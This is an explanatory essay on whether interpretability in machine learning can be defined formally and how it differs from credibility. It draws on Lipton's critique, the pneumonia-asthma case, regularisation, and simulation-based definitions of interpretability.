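# Can interpretability be defined formally, and how does it differ from credibility?

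## What does it mean to ask for a model's reasons?

Interpretability, in machine learning, is broadly a person's ability to understand how or why a model produces its outputs. People demand it most where a wrong output can hurt someone, as in medicine or the courts. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that papers used the word for several distinct ideas and that it had "no formal technical meaning". Researchers have since proposed formal definitions. In *Learning Credible Models*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018) also defined a related property, credibility. A model is credible, roughly, when it relies on the features that experts already accept as relevant and predicts no worse for it. Both discussions assume some vocabulary, most of which can be illustrated with a 1990s study of pneumonia patients.

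### Models, features and weights

A supervised model is a procedure that turns a description of a case into a prediction. A computer fits it to past cases with known outcomes. The aim of the pneumonia study was to predict which patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals. Clinicians chose 46 features, the model's input variables, including age, heart rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. About 11 per cent of the patients died.

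A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here the x's are one patient's feature values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A positive weight means that the score rises with the feature, a negative one that it falls. A logistic model then converts the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

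A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A score of −2.2 gives about 0.10, close to the average risk in the pneumonia data, and adding one point to that score raises the probability to 0.23. Anyone who knows the weight on asthma can therefore work out how much a history of asthma changes the prediction.

A neural network is made of layers of weighted sums. Cooper and colleagues trained one with 63 inputs (some features went in twice, as a raw number and as a range), eight hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a smooth curve, and the output unit combines the results. The network had about 600 weights, which is tiny by present standards, but it is already too hard to interpret because the influence of asthma passes through the same hidden units as everything else. Cooper and colleagues described it as a weakness that a trained network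 is hard to inspect to see what it has learned, and hard to correct with medical knowledge that the data lack.

### Scoring the predictions

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a measure of the gap between predictions and outcomes. Researchers leave some cases out of training so they can test the model on cases it hasn't seen. The pneumonia researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.

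Test accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. It can mislead badly when one outcome is rare. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, learned sets of if-then rules from the same data, and their most accurate set was right 89.9 per cent of the time. It did this by marking nearly everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. Marking every patient as low risk would have been right 89.6 per cent of the time. The clinicians wanted a death rate of no more than about 1 per cent in the "low risk" group, and a rule set that met this standard was right only 44.6 per cent of the time.

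AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids some of this trouble. The curve plots the true cases a model catches against the false alarms it raises as the cut-off between "high" and "low" moves. The area equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the pneumonia records two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and got AUCs of 0.843 from a logistic model and 0.858 from their best model.

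Lipton pointed out that the usual evaluation measures require only the predictions and the true outcomes. This is true of accuracy and AUC, so two models that make identical predictions get identical scores on both, even if their weights differ.

### When two features move together

Different weights can easily produce identical predictions. If two features always take the same value x, then w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x, so only the sum of the weights affects the output. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, gives the example of a sum of 10, which a model can reach with weights of 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 100 and −90. All three pairs give the same loss, but a person would interpret each differently, concluding from the first that the second feature is irrelevant and from the third that it strongly lowers the outcome. Medical records seldom contain exact duplicates,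 but near duplicates are common. For example, urea nitrogen and creatinine, two blood tests on the pneumonia list, both tend to rise when the kidneys fail.

Since the data cannot settle which feature should carry the weight, something else has to. Often it is a regularisation penalty, a term that training minimises along with the loss:

loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In LASSO the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂| + …, and in ridge regression it is the sum of their squares, w₁² + w₂² + …. With the total held at 10, the three splits cost this much:

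| Weights on the two features | LASSO penalty | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 and −90 | 190 | 18,100 |

When two features are identical, ridge regression splits the weight evenly between them. LASSO excludes any split with a negative weight but scores all the others equally, including 10 and 0 or 5 and 5. Zou and Hastie (2005) proved both results in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They also observed that when features are very similar but not identical, LASSO tends to keep one of the group and drop the others.

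People still use LASSO because it sets some weights to exactly zero, and a model with few non-zero weights (a "sparse" model) is easier to read. For a linear model with uncorrelated features, ridge divides every weight by 1 + λ, while LASSO moves every weight toward zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 2, weights of 3 and 0.4 become 1 and 0.13 under ridge, but 2 and 0 under LASSO. Neither penalty takes medical knowledge into account. If LASSO drops a blood test that doctors trust and keeps another that carries almost the same information, the model may predict just as well but look odd to doctors.

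### Attributions and saliency maps

To explain a single prediction, people often want an attribution, which is a score for each feature meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. In a model that adds up separate terms, the terms themselves can serve as attributions. Caruana and colleagues built such a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, whose predicted probability was 0.93, the largest contribution to the score was 0.314, from a record of 40 inpatient visits. A neural network's output doesn't divide into separate terms in this way, so researchers compute attributions with a further procedure after training. For images, the usual form is a saliency map. One common version shades each pixel according to how much a small change in it would alter the output. Lipton groups saliency maps with post-hoc explanations, which draw information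 from a trained model and need not show how it works.

### The asthma rule

One of the methods in the pneumonia project learned rules that a doctor could read one at a time, such as "if age is under 23 and blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, predict low risk". Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the project's datasets, the method also learned that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

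The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and by this account the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But using the rule to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because a hospital that sent asthma patients home would deny them the care that had kept such patients alive.

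The project team could read the rule, and rejected it. The team also gave up its neural networks, the most accurate models it had, and used logistic regression instead. This lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77 on one dataset, but by only about 0.02 on the 14,199 records. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and the team knew ways to repair that, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But the team worried about patterns that nobody had spotted. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anybody could find and change by hand.

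The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the features but don't report the rule, so the story depends on a later account by Caruana, who took part in the study. The pattern is better supported, because asthma again lowered the predicted risk when Caruana and colleagues fitted a new readable model to the old records. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original study had not flagged, also lowered it.

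The reason asthma patients die less often is less clear than most retellings suggest. Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues (2014), in *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease*, compared 2,700 Swiss inpatients who had pneumonia and asthma with matched patients who had no chronic lung disease. Of the asthma patients, 1.4 per cent died, compared with 4.8 per cent of the others. The researchers lacked data on intensive care and drugs, and thought that earlier treatment, inhaled steroids or a different immune response might explain the gap. Zein and Erzurum (2017), in *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, also found fewer deaths among American inpatients with asthma who had pneumonia or certain other infections. But those patients went to intensive care less often than others, which does not fit the standard account well. Terraneo, Polverino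 and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, found that asthma patients were younger than other patients and did about as well. These findings do not justify using the rule to decide admissions, since the Swiss and American figures also describe people who were already in hospital.

### Four questions in one

To ask for a model's reasons is to ask at least four things, and the pneumonia models give different answers to them.

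*Can I follow the model?* The rules did well here because a doctor could take out one rule and judge it. The full rule sets in the 1997 comparison were large, with 90 to 427 rules and an average of 475 parameters, not so far below the network's 600 or so. I doubt anyone could have held a whole set in mind.

*Is the explanation true of the model?* A rule is part of the model itself, so quoting it cannot misreport what the program contains. It can still mislead about a particular patient, because the program added up the strengths of conflicting rules on each side, and an asthma patient with very low blood pressure might well have come out as high risk. The danger is greater with a network, because an attribution is a separate calculation about the network's calculation. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) separates predictive accuracy, how well a model fits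 the world, from descriptive accuracy, how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. An attribution that gave asthma no influence on the network would have reassured a doctor, but it would have been false if the network had learned the asthma pattern.

*Does it fit what I know?* The asthma rule did not fit what doctors knew, but other parts of the 2015 model did. For example, the model predicted higher risk for urea nitrogen levels above 50, which is consistent with what doctors know about kidney damage and heart failure. A doctor has to understand a rule to see that it contradicts medical knowledge, so a mismatch is evidence that the rule is readable, though it is also a reason to doubt that the rule is medically correct. It doesn't prove the rule wrong, because expert knowledge can be incomplete, and the conflicting studies of asthma suggest that it was in this case.

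*Should I rely on it?* That depends on the use. Caruana remarked that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before a hospital uses it for admissions. An insurer can assume patients will get the usual care, whereas the hospital is deciding whether to provide it. A high test score does not help the hospital, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the asthma pattern held for them too. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged as a weakness their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Testing this properly would have required doctors to assign patients to home or hospital at random, which would have been unethical.

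### What makes a definition formal

A definition is formal when it states its conditions precisely enough that two people who apply it to the same model will classify it the same way. "A linear model is sparse if at most ten of its weights differ from zero" is formal, even though the threshold of ten is arbitrary. Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as the degree to which a method "objectively captures" the relationships a model has learned. This definition is not formal as it stands, because it gives no way to measure that degree. Lipton discusses the idea that a person should be able to work through a model's calculation in reasonable time, but concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, so two readers could set different time limits and classify the same model differently.

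A definition of interpretability can be exact without being useful. If interpretable models were defined as those with an even number of weights, everyone could agree on which models qualified. A useful definition also has to pick out, more or less, the models that people do understand, and only a test with people can show whether it does. Whether someone can follow a model depends on who is reading and for how long, so a formal definition must either specify the reader or use a property of the model as a proxy, such as its number of weights. Agreement with expert knowledge raises a similar difficulty, because someone must first choose the experts and write down what they know.

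## Why did Lipton say that interpretability has no single meaning?

Lipton first raised the matter in a 2015 KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. He doubted that the common claim that logistic regression is interpretable and neural networks are black boxes held for models of realistic size. Suppose a logistic model diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. A doctor might expect a positive weight on sugar intake and a negative one on exercise. But if the features also include blood glucose, which predicts diabetes much better, training shifts weight onto glucose, and a feature that should raise the risk may end up with a negative weight. Anyone who read the weights as facts about diabetes would then draw false conclusions.

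In 2016, Lipton observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had managed to write down, or the term was ill-defined and claims made with it had a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton favored the second explanation because papers gave different reasons for wanting interpretability and different accounts of which models have it, and some of these conflicted.

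Lipton's dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because people can share a rough idea and still apply it differently, as they do with "health". A lack of agreement therefore doesn't prove that the word has no common core of meaning. Lipton also read the literature without counting anything. But this evidence is nearly enough for the argument, because if two papers use "interpretability" in different senses, nobody can compare their claims until each paper defines the term.

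### Five things people want

Lipton thought that people ask for interpretability when the objective a model was trained on doesn't match what they care about in use. An employer may want a hiring model to respect ethics and the law as well as pick productive staff, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a function of the predictions. Lipton added in the 2018 reprint that if anyone could, they would put it in the training objective and consider the problem solved.

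Many papers said that people need interpretability to trust a model. If trust means confidence that the model predicts well, a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, understanding it might help even if that served no other purpose. Trust can also depend on which cases a model gets wrong. Someone might hand over control to a model that fails only where people fail too, since the results should be no worse than a person's, but not to one that fails on cases people find easy.

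Others wanted to learn about causes. A regression can show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, but an unobserved factor could always be responsible for both. Reading the model can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then have to test by other means.

A third aim was transferability, meaning that the model keeps working when conditions change. Lipton's examples of failure included the asthma rule and credit scoring. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Yet borrowers can improve one input, their debt ratio, by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which does not make them more able to repay. The model's readability did not prevent this and may well help people game the score.

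Some users want information more than a decision. Lipton compared them to a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could answer by naming a conference, but the student can't combine a bare name with what they already know. Similarly, a diagnosis model might be more useful if it pointed to similar past patients instead of giving only a diagnosis, even if this revealed nothing about how the model worked.

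The last aim was fair and ethical decisions. American courts were using predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and new European rules seemed to give people a right to an explanation. Lipton argued that such an explanation is useful only if it rests on falsifiable claims and the person affected can contest them and get the decision changed. Little published work dealt with this.

A method can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. Similar past cases might help a doctor think about a diagnosis, but a rejected borrower could not learn from them what the decision was based on. This is why Lipton wanted to know what a method was for before judging it.

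### Transparency at three levels

Lipton divided the proposed methods into those that aim at transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model works, and those that give post-hoc explanations. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the training algorithm.

Lipton used *simulatability* to mean that a person can work through a model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton thought that disagreement about what is reasonable could span only a few orders of magnitude, since human capacity is so limited. It is harder to decide whether the person must grasp the whole model or only follow a single prediction. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the last answer. A full tree with 20 levels has about a million end points, too many for anyone to survey, but any single prediction takes only 20 steps, so the tree is simulatable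 only by the second standard.

*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a decision tree might represent "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed features. Lipton warned that even an intuitive weight can be fragile. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age.

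In an invented example, 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people are vaccinated. Vaccination cuts the risk of flu from 10 to 6 per cent among the old and from 2 to 1 per cent among the young. Overall, however, 5 per cent of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 3.6 per cent of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model that predicts flu without using age would therefore give vaccination a positive weight, while one that includes age would give it a negative weight. Both weights are easy to read, but only the negative one reflects the benefit of the vaccine.

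*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. If two features are identical, this requires something like a ridge penalty. Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers had no such guarantee for deep networks and did not understand why the training methods worked.

### Explanations after the fact

People are not transparent in any of these ways. They do explain their decisions, though the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Lipton used this to show that transparency and post-hoc explanation embody different ideas of interpretability, since a human brain is fairly interpretable by the standard of post-hoc explanation even though it is not transparent.

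Post-hoc explanations come in four kinds, the first of which is text. Samantha Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose moves in a game and a second to describe the strategy in words. The second model learned to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its output could sound right even if it had little to do with how the first model chose its moves.

Visualisations are meant to show what a network has learned. In one well-known case, researchers altered an image to excite certain units inside a network more strongly, and dog faces appeared all over it, probably because the training images included so many animals. Local explanations describe a model's behaviour only near a single input. They include saliency maps, which may change a great deal when one pixel moves, and LIME, which fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour near that input. A system can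 also explain by example, reporting which training cases the network represents most similarly to the current one, much as doctors cite case studies.

Lipton criticized these methods more harshly in the reprint, complaining that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred. A user of LIME, for example, must choose settings such as how to divide an image into patches, and nobody can say which settings are correct without a defined objective.

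### Conflicting verdicts

As evidence that a model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another, Lipton cited a study of intensive care. In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) predicted 128 diagnoses from 10,401 stays at a children's hospital in Los Angeles. Staff had recorded 13 variables, such as heart rate and blood pH, at irregular times. The best model was a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in order and retains information from earlier ones. For each hour, it received the 13 values and 13 markers showing which were missing. Its AUC, pooled over all the diagnoses, was 0.873.

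Logistic regression on hourly values and the same kind of markers reached only 0.824. The researchers had to build 1,040 features by hand to raise this to 0.847. One was the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a patient's blood pH over the first 12 hours. Another was the standard deviation of the marker for missing glucose readings, which few doctors would find intuitive.

Lipton concluded that linear models could approach the network's performance here only by giving up decomposability. That is true of the inputs, but the definition also covers weights and calculations, and a network with two layers of 128 memory cells has over 200,000 weights with no obvious meaning. So the network's inputs were easier to understand than those of the linear models, but its weights were much harder to understand.

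Nor could anyone simulate it. The regression needs 1,040 multiplications per diagnosis, almost three hours' work at ten seconds each, while the network needs over 200,000 for every hour of a patient's stay. But networks can be small. The pneumonia network of the 1990s, with about 600 weights, would take under two hours. It did a different job from the regression, so the comparison is only about their form:

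| Sense of interpretability | Regression on 1,040 engineered features | Pneumonia network with about 600 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Worse: more steps by hand | Better: fewer steps |
| Decomposability of inputs | Worse: many obscure features | Better: age, heart rate, blood tests |
| Decomposability of weights | Better: one weight per feature | Worse: hidden units mix the features |
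| Algorithmic transparency | Better: one solution, given a ridge penalty | Worse: no such guarantee |

Picking a single winner requires deciding which rows matter, and that depends on the purpose. A regulator who wants to know what happens on retraining might care most about the last row, while a doctor might care most about the second.

The intensive-care study also shows that an input can be easy to understand even though doctors would not want a model to use it. A network given only the missing-value markers, and none of the measurements, had an AUC of 0.841, so it was predicting from the staff's choice of tests. Lipton and colleagues cited the asthma case and warned that using a model might change how staff treat patients, which would invalidate its predictions.

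### What Lipton concluded

So the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true in some senses and false in others. Lipton concluded that researchers should state which definition they are using whenever they make a claim about interpretability. A researcher who claims some form of transparency can show directly that the model has it. A researcher who offers post-hoc explanations should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it.

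Lipton also warned that requiring transparency can lead to worse results. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks, and a hospital that chose a weaker model to win doctors' confidence might end up with worse care. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, a widespread belief behind such warnings. Rudin argued that when data have meaningful features, complex models often do no better than simple ones.

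The two positions are compatible, because Lipton said only that transparency reduces accuracy in some cases. The evidence so far also fits both. On the 14,199 pneumonia records, giving up the network lowered AUC by only about 0.02. In intensive care the gap was 0.05 on hourly values, and a researcher can spend weeks or months trying to narrow such a gap. Even then the regression remained 0.026 behind, and its features had become hard to understand.

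Lipton's warning most relevant to credibility is about post-hoc explanations that developers tune to "placate subjective demands". If a developer keeps whichever kind of explanation people rate highest, nothing in the process selects for truth. The resulting explanations may be plausible but misleading, even if nobody intends this. Lipton compared this to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership", often disguising racial or gender discrimination.

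Language models have since made the problem more pressing, because many of them produce a chain of thought, a written series of steps toward an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives much the same warning about medicine. A chain of thought can look like clinical reasoning, and a doctor who mistakes it for the actual basis of the answer may neglect the evidence about the patient. The law judges doctors by what a reasonable physician would do, and the paper argues that a misleading explanation makes that standard harder to meet.

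This does not rule out defining interpretability. Lipton listed "more specific definitions" among the aims of the 2016 paper, and it offers some, but they are not formal because they depend on what counts as reasonable or intuitive. Others have tried to make simulatability exact. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), which Lipton co-wrote, proposes measuring an explanation's value by how much it helps a second model learn to predict the outputs of the model being explained.

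Lipton still saw uses for the word. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which Lipton wrote with Jacob Steinhardt, lists interpretability among "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack several meanings together. Such words can be useful in ordinary speech or as the name of a goal, and an overarching idea may unite their meanings, a possibility that the 2016 dilemma left out. They become a problem when someone uses one in a technical argument as though it named a single quantity.

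### What won't the doctor accept?

Researchers often justified work on interpretability by saying that doctors would refuse a diagnosis from an unexplained neural network. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, asked what the doctor is refusing, what the doctor wants instead, and whether any technique could provide it. There may be no such technique. For example, if bank customers demanded that whoever decides on a loan understand what a loan is, no explanation method could make a supervised model acceptable, because the model doesn't have that understanding.

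People also blamed neural networks for faults that simpler models share. Fitting a linear model doesn't separate essential correlations from spurious ones or ensure fairness either. So if a doctor objects to spurious correlations, switching to a linear model would at most make them easier to spot.

Lipton was equally impatient with people who dismissed the subject on the grounds that humans can't explain their decisions. Every speaker at the conference in California could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to the trip. People lie, and their explanations leave things out, but almost everyone still asks others for reasons. Lipton said that a linear model is interpretable if the word means simple, and may be if it means able to give verbal explanations. The model is "decidedly not" interpretable if the word means able to explain what in the world its predictions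 depend on, and for a person all three answers are nearly the reverse.

Lipton complained that few researchers had asked the doctors. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) did so in *What Clinicians Want*, questioning ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked each clinician to imagine scenarios such as an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. The clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. All ten wanted to know the clinically relevant features behind a prediction, and wanted these to agree with evidence-based practice. They could accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short. Explanations that cite similar past patients, one of Lipton's four kinds, did not appeal to them when time was short.

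This comes closer to a demand for credibility than for transparency. But ten people who already knew about machine learning don't represent the profession, and other clinicians have answered differently. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads heart traces, most clinicians did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was highly accurate. Several compared their own expertise to a black box. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 American academic physicians, asked those who had not adopted AI why. Of these 144 people, 58.3 per cent cited a poor understanding of AI and 56.3 per cent cited distrust of its accuracy.

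Other people want explanations that reflect their own thinking. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, another interview study, seven participants favoured explanations that fitted their mental model, and a senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Such explanations may be quick to use, but a developer who tuned explanations to please users would also arrive at them, whether or not the model worked that way.

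### Ten years later

Lipton based his 2016 argument on a reading of selected papers. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) conducted a quantitative survey for *Position*, which argues that the field should work on foundations before inventing more methods. They searched abstracts from the three main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "interpretable" and "explainability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to keep only papers mainly about explaining models. They describe the remaining 617 papers as being from 2023 and 2024, although their detailed results include ICLR 2025. The language model then answered 20 true-or-false questions about each paper.

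Of the papers reviewed, 11 per cent claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability, with a range from 7 to 16 per cent across the six conferences, while 77 per cent proposed a new method. In 2017 Lipton had complained that the field had too many methods and no agreed problems for them to solve, and these figures suggest that the complaint still applies.

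The count is rough, however. To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with it on 22 (88 per cent). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. The checks were also spread across all 20 questions, so perhaps only one or two concerned definitions. The 12 per cent error rate is as large as the share of papers found to offer a formal definition. If every error were a missed definition, the true share would be about 23 per cent, and if the errors went the other way it could be close to zero. Either way, most papers offered no formal definition.

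Whether that vindicates Lipton depends on what counts as a definition. Lipton asked for specific definitions, which need not be mathematical, and Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that a problem statement can be precise without being purely mathematical. They praise work on counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. Such a paper has a clear target, but it might still count as a "no" if it never defines explainability in general. There is also no comparable count for 2016, so it's unclear from the figures whether matters have improved.

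Researchers still don't agree on the vocabulary. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that some researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of a newer term, "mechanistic interpretability", a label for research on the inner workings of neural networks. In the strictest use, a study must identify causal mechanisms inside the network. In a looser one, any examination of its internals qualifies. Some people apply the term only to work from one community of researchers, so whether an experiment counts as mechanistic may depend on who ran it. Others apply it to the whole field of interpretability.

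Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who use these methods. Of 43 respondents, nine worked only with models that are readable by design, and the main results cover the other 34, most of them academics. Asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, they could choose several answers:

| How respondents checked explanations | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
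| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were unsure | 8.8% |

The sample is small and may over-represent enthusiasts, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the most common check was agreement with experts, and five of the 34 people saw no need to check an explanation that matched their own expectations. 44.1 per cent said they did not know how to judge the quality of an explanation.

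Agreement with experts is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If the pneumonia network had learned the asthma pattern, a faithful attribution would have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk of death. A doctor using this test would have rejected that attribution, even though it had correctly exposed a fault in the model. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge can show whether a model relies on features that experts accept, but only after someone has established by other means that the explanation is accurate.

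## Can interpretability be defined by what a user can predict?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do in a new case. Researchers can test this without asking whether the person agrees with the model, which avoids the problem with judging explanations by expert opinion. Prediction can also make Lipton's notion of simulatability exact. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could work through its calculation in a reasonable time. A formal definition can specify who that person is and compare their predictions with the model's outputs.

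### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition isn't formal, because it doesn't specify which terms are understandable, and they admitted that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They proposed instead to reach working definitions through experiments.

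Like Lipton, they thought people need explanations when the training objective leaves out something they care about. Software that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need to explain its decisions, because its mistakes do little harm or the problem is well studied.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded test, experts do the real job with the help of an explanation. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and researchers count the errors. The baseline is how well human-written explanations help other people do the same job. A human-grounded test uses a simplified task, so lay people can take part and the study costs less. A functionally-grounded test involves no people. It scores the model on a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, and is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy corresponds to understanding.

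One of their simplified tasks is forward simulation. A participant sees an explanation and an input, and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A doctor who correctly predicts that the pneumonia model will rate an asthma patient as low risk passes, even if the doctor thinks the rating is absurd. In a related task, counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and says what change to the input would alter it.

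The results will depend on the situation as well as the explanation. A doctor at the bedside may have a minute, while a scientist studying a large dataset may have days. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested collecting results in a large table, with a row for each real task and a column for each method, then searching it for the factors that make tasks alike. Each cell would need its own study, which they acknowledged would be expensive.

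### How much does the explanation help?

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a number in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, described it as the first formal, quantifiable definition they knew of. A procedure passes information to a target, which may be a person or another program. If e is the target's expected error on some task without the information, and e′ its expected error with it, the procedure is δ-interpretable for that target and task when

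e′ ≤ δ × e

Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 20 patients in 100 unaided, 15 after studying a set of rules, and 18 after studying saliency maps. The smallest δ is 0.75 for the rules and 0.9 for the maps, so the rules are more interpretable to this doctor. A value above 1 would mean that the doctor made more errors with the information than without it.

Comparing the two errors is useful because some models are easy to predict without any explanation. The most accurate rule set that Ambrosino and colleagues learned from the pneumonia records marked about 99 per cent of the test patients as low risk. Someone who always answered "low risk" without reading the rules would therefore mispredict its output only about 1 per cent of the time. When the task is to predict the output, we count only how much an explanation reduces that error.

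But people can improve without understanding the model. A doctor who is told to copy the model whenever in doubt might make fewer mistakes, and by this definition the advice would count as interpretable. The definition therefore measures usefulness for a task. If the task is to predict the model's outputs, usefulness comes closer to understanding. Pruthi, Lipton and others propose a version of this that trains a second model to make the predictions. Using a program in place of a person makes the test easier to run, but the result then applies to the program, and researchers still have to show that people learn from the same explanations.

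Naming the target also raises the question of who it should be. Tomsett and colleagues listed six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system, including those who build it, operate it, make decisions with it, are subject to those decisions or audit it. A rejected loan applicant may want to know how to get a better score, while the lender may fear that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. It can also be unclear who fills a role. In a medical example, Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the doctor or the patient makes the final decision, so "interpretable to the decision-maker" could mean interpretable to either of them.

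### Guessing what the model will say about a flat

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested forward simulation directly. Across several experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, the researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only its predictions. For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

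Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions. We would expect this from a definition based on simulation, and it supports using few features and visible weights as proxies. But these participants did not follow the model's predictions more closely than others. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its prediction for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded them.

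The study tested lay people with small linear models, so doctors using a diagnostic system might behave differently. Still, people often want interpretability so that they can catch errors, and in this study the display that helped people predict a model made it harder for them to catch its errors. A definition based on prediction may therefore be a good definition of simulatability but miss what the hospital wants.

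### Understanding or agreement?

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, also use the term δ-interpretable, but for something else. They compare two systems, A and B. On an input x that both can take, B is δ-interpretable by A if

distance(A(x), B(x)) < δ

The distance might be the gap between two probabilities. If the condition holds on a fraction u of B's inputs, then B is δ-interpretable by A to degree u. For instance, if a doctor's risk estimates fall within 0.05 of a model's for 900 of 1,000 patients, the model is 0.05-interpretable by the doctor to degree 0.9. Shrinking δ to 0.01 cannot raise the degree.

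This definition treats agreement as understanding. A doctor who knew about the asthma pattern could explain why the pneumonia model gave an asthma patient a low risk. But the doctor's own estimate would be higher, so the model would not count as interpretable for that patient. And two doctors who reached the same diagnosis for unrelated reasons would count as understanding each other. Forward simulation avoids both results because participants predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

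Pan and Zhang give a stricter version, which would rule out the doctors who agree by accident. Each intermediate result in B must lie within δ of a corresponding result in A, though A may have extra steps. If A is a person and B is a neural network that reads handwritten digits, every layer of the network must compute something that the person also uses as an intermediate step.

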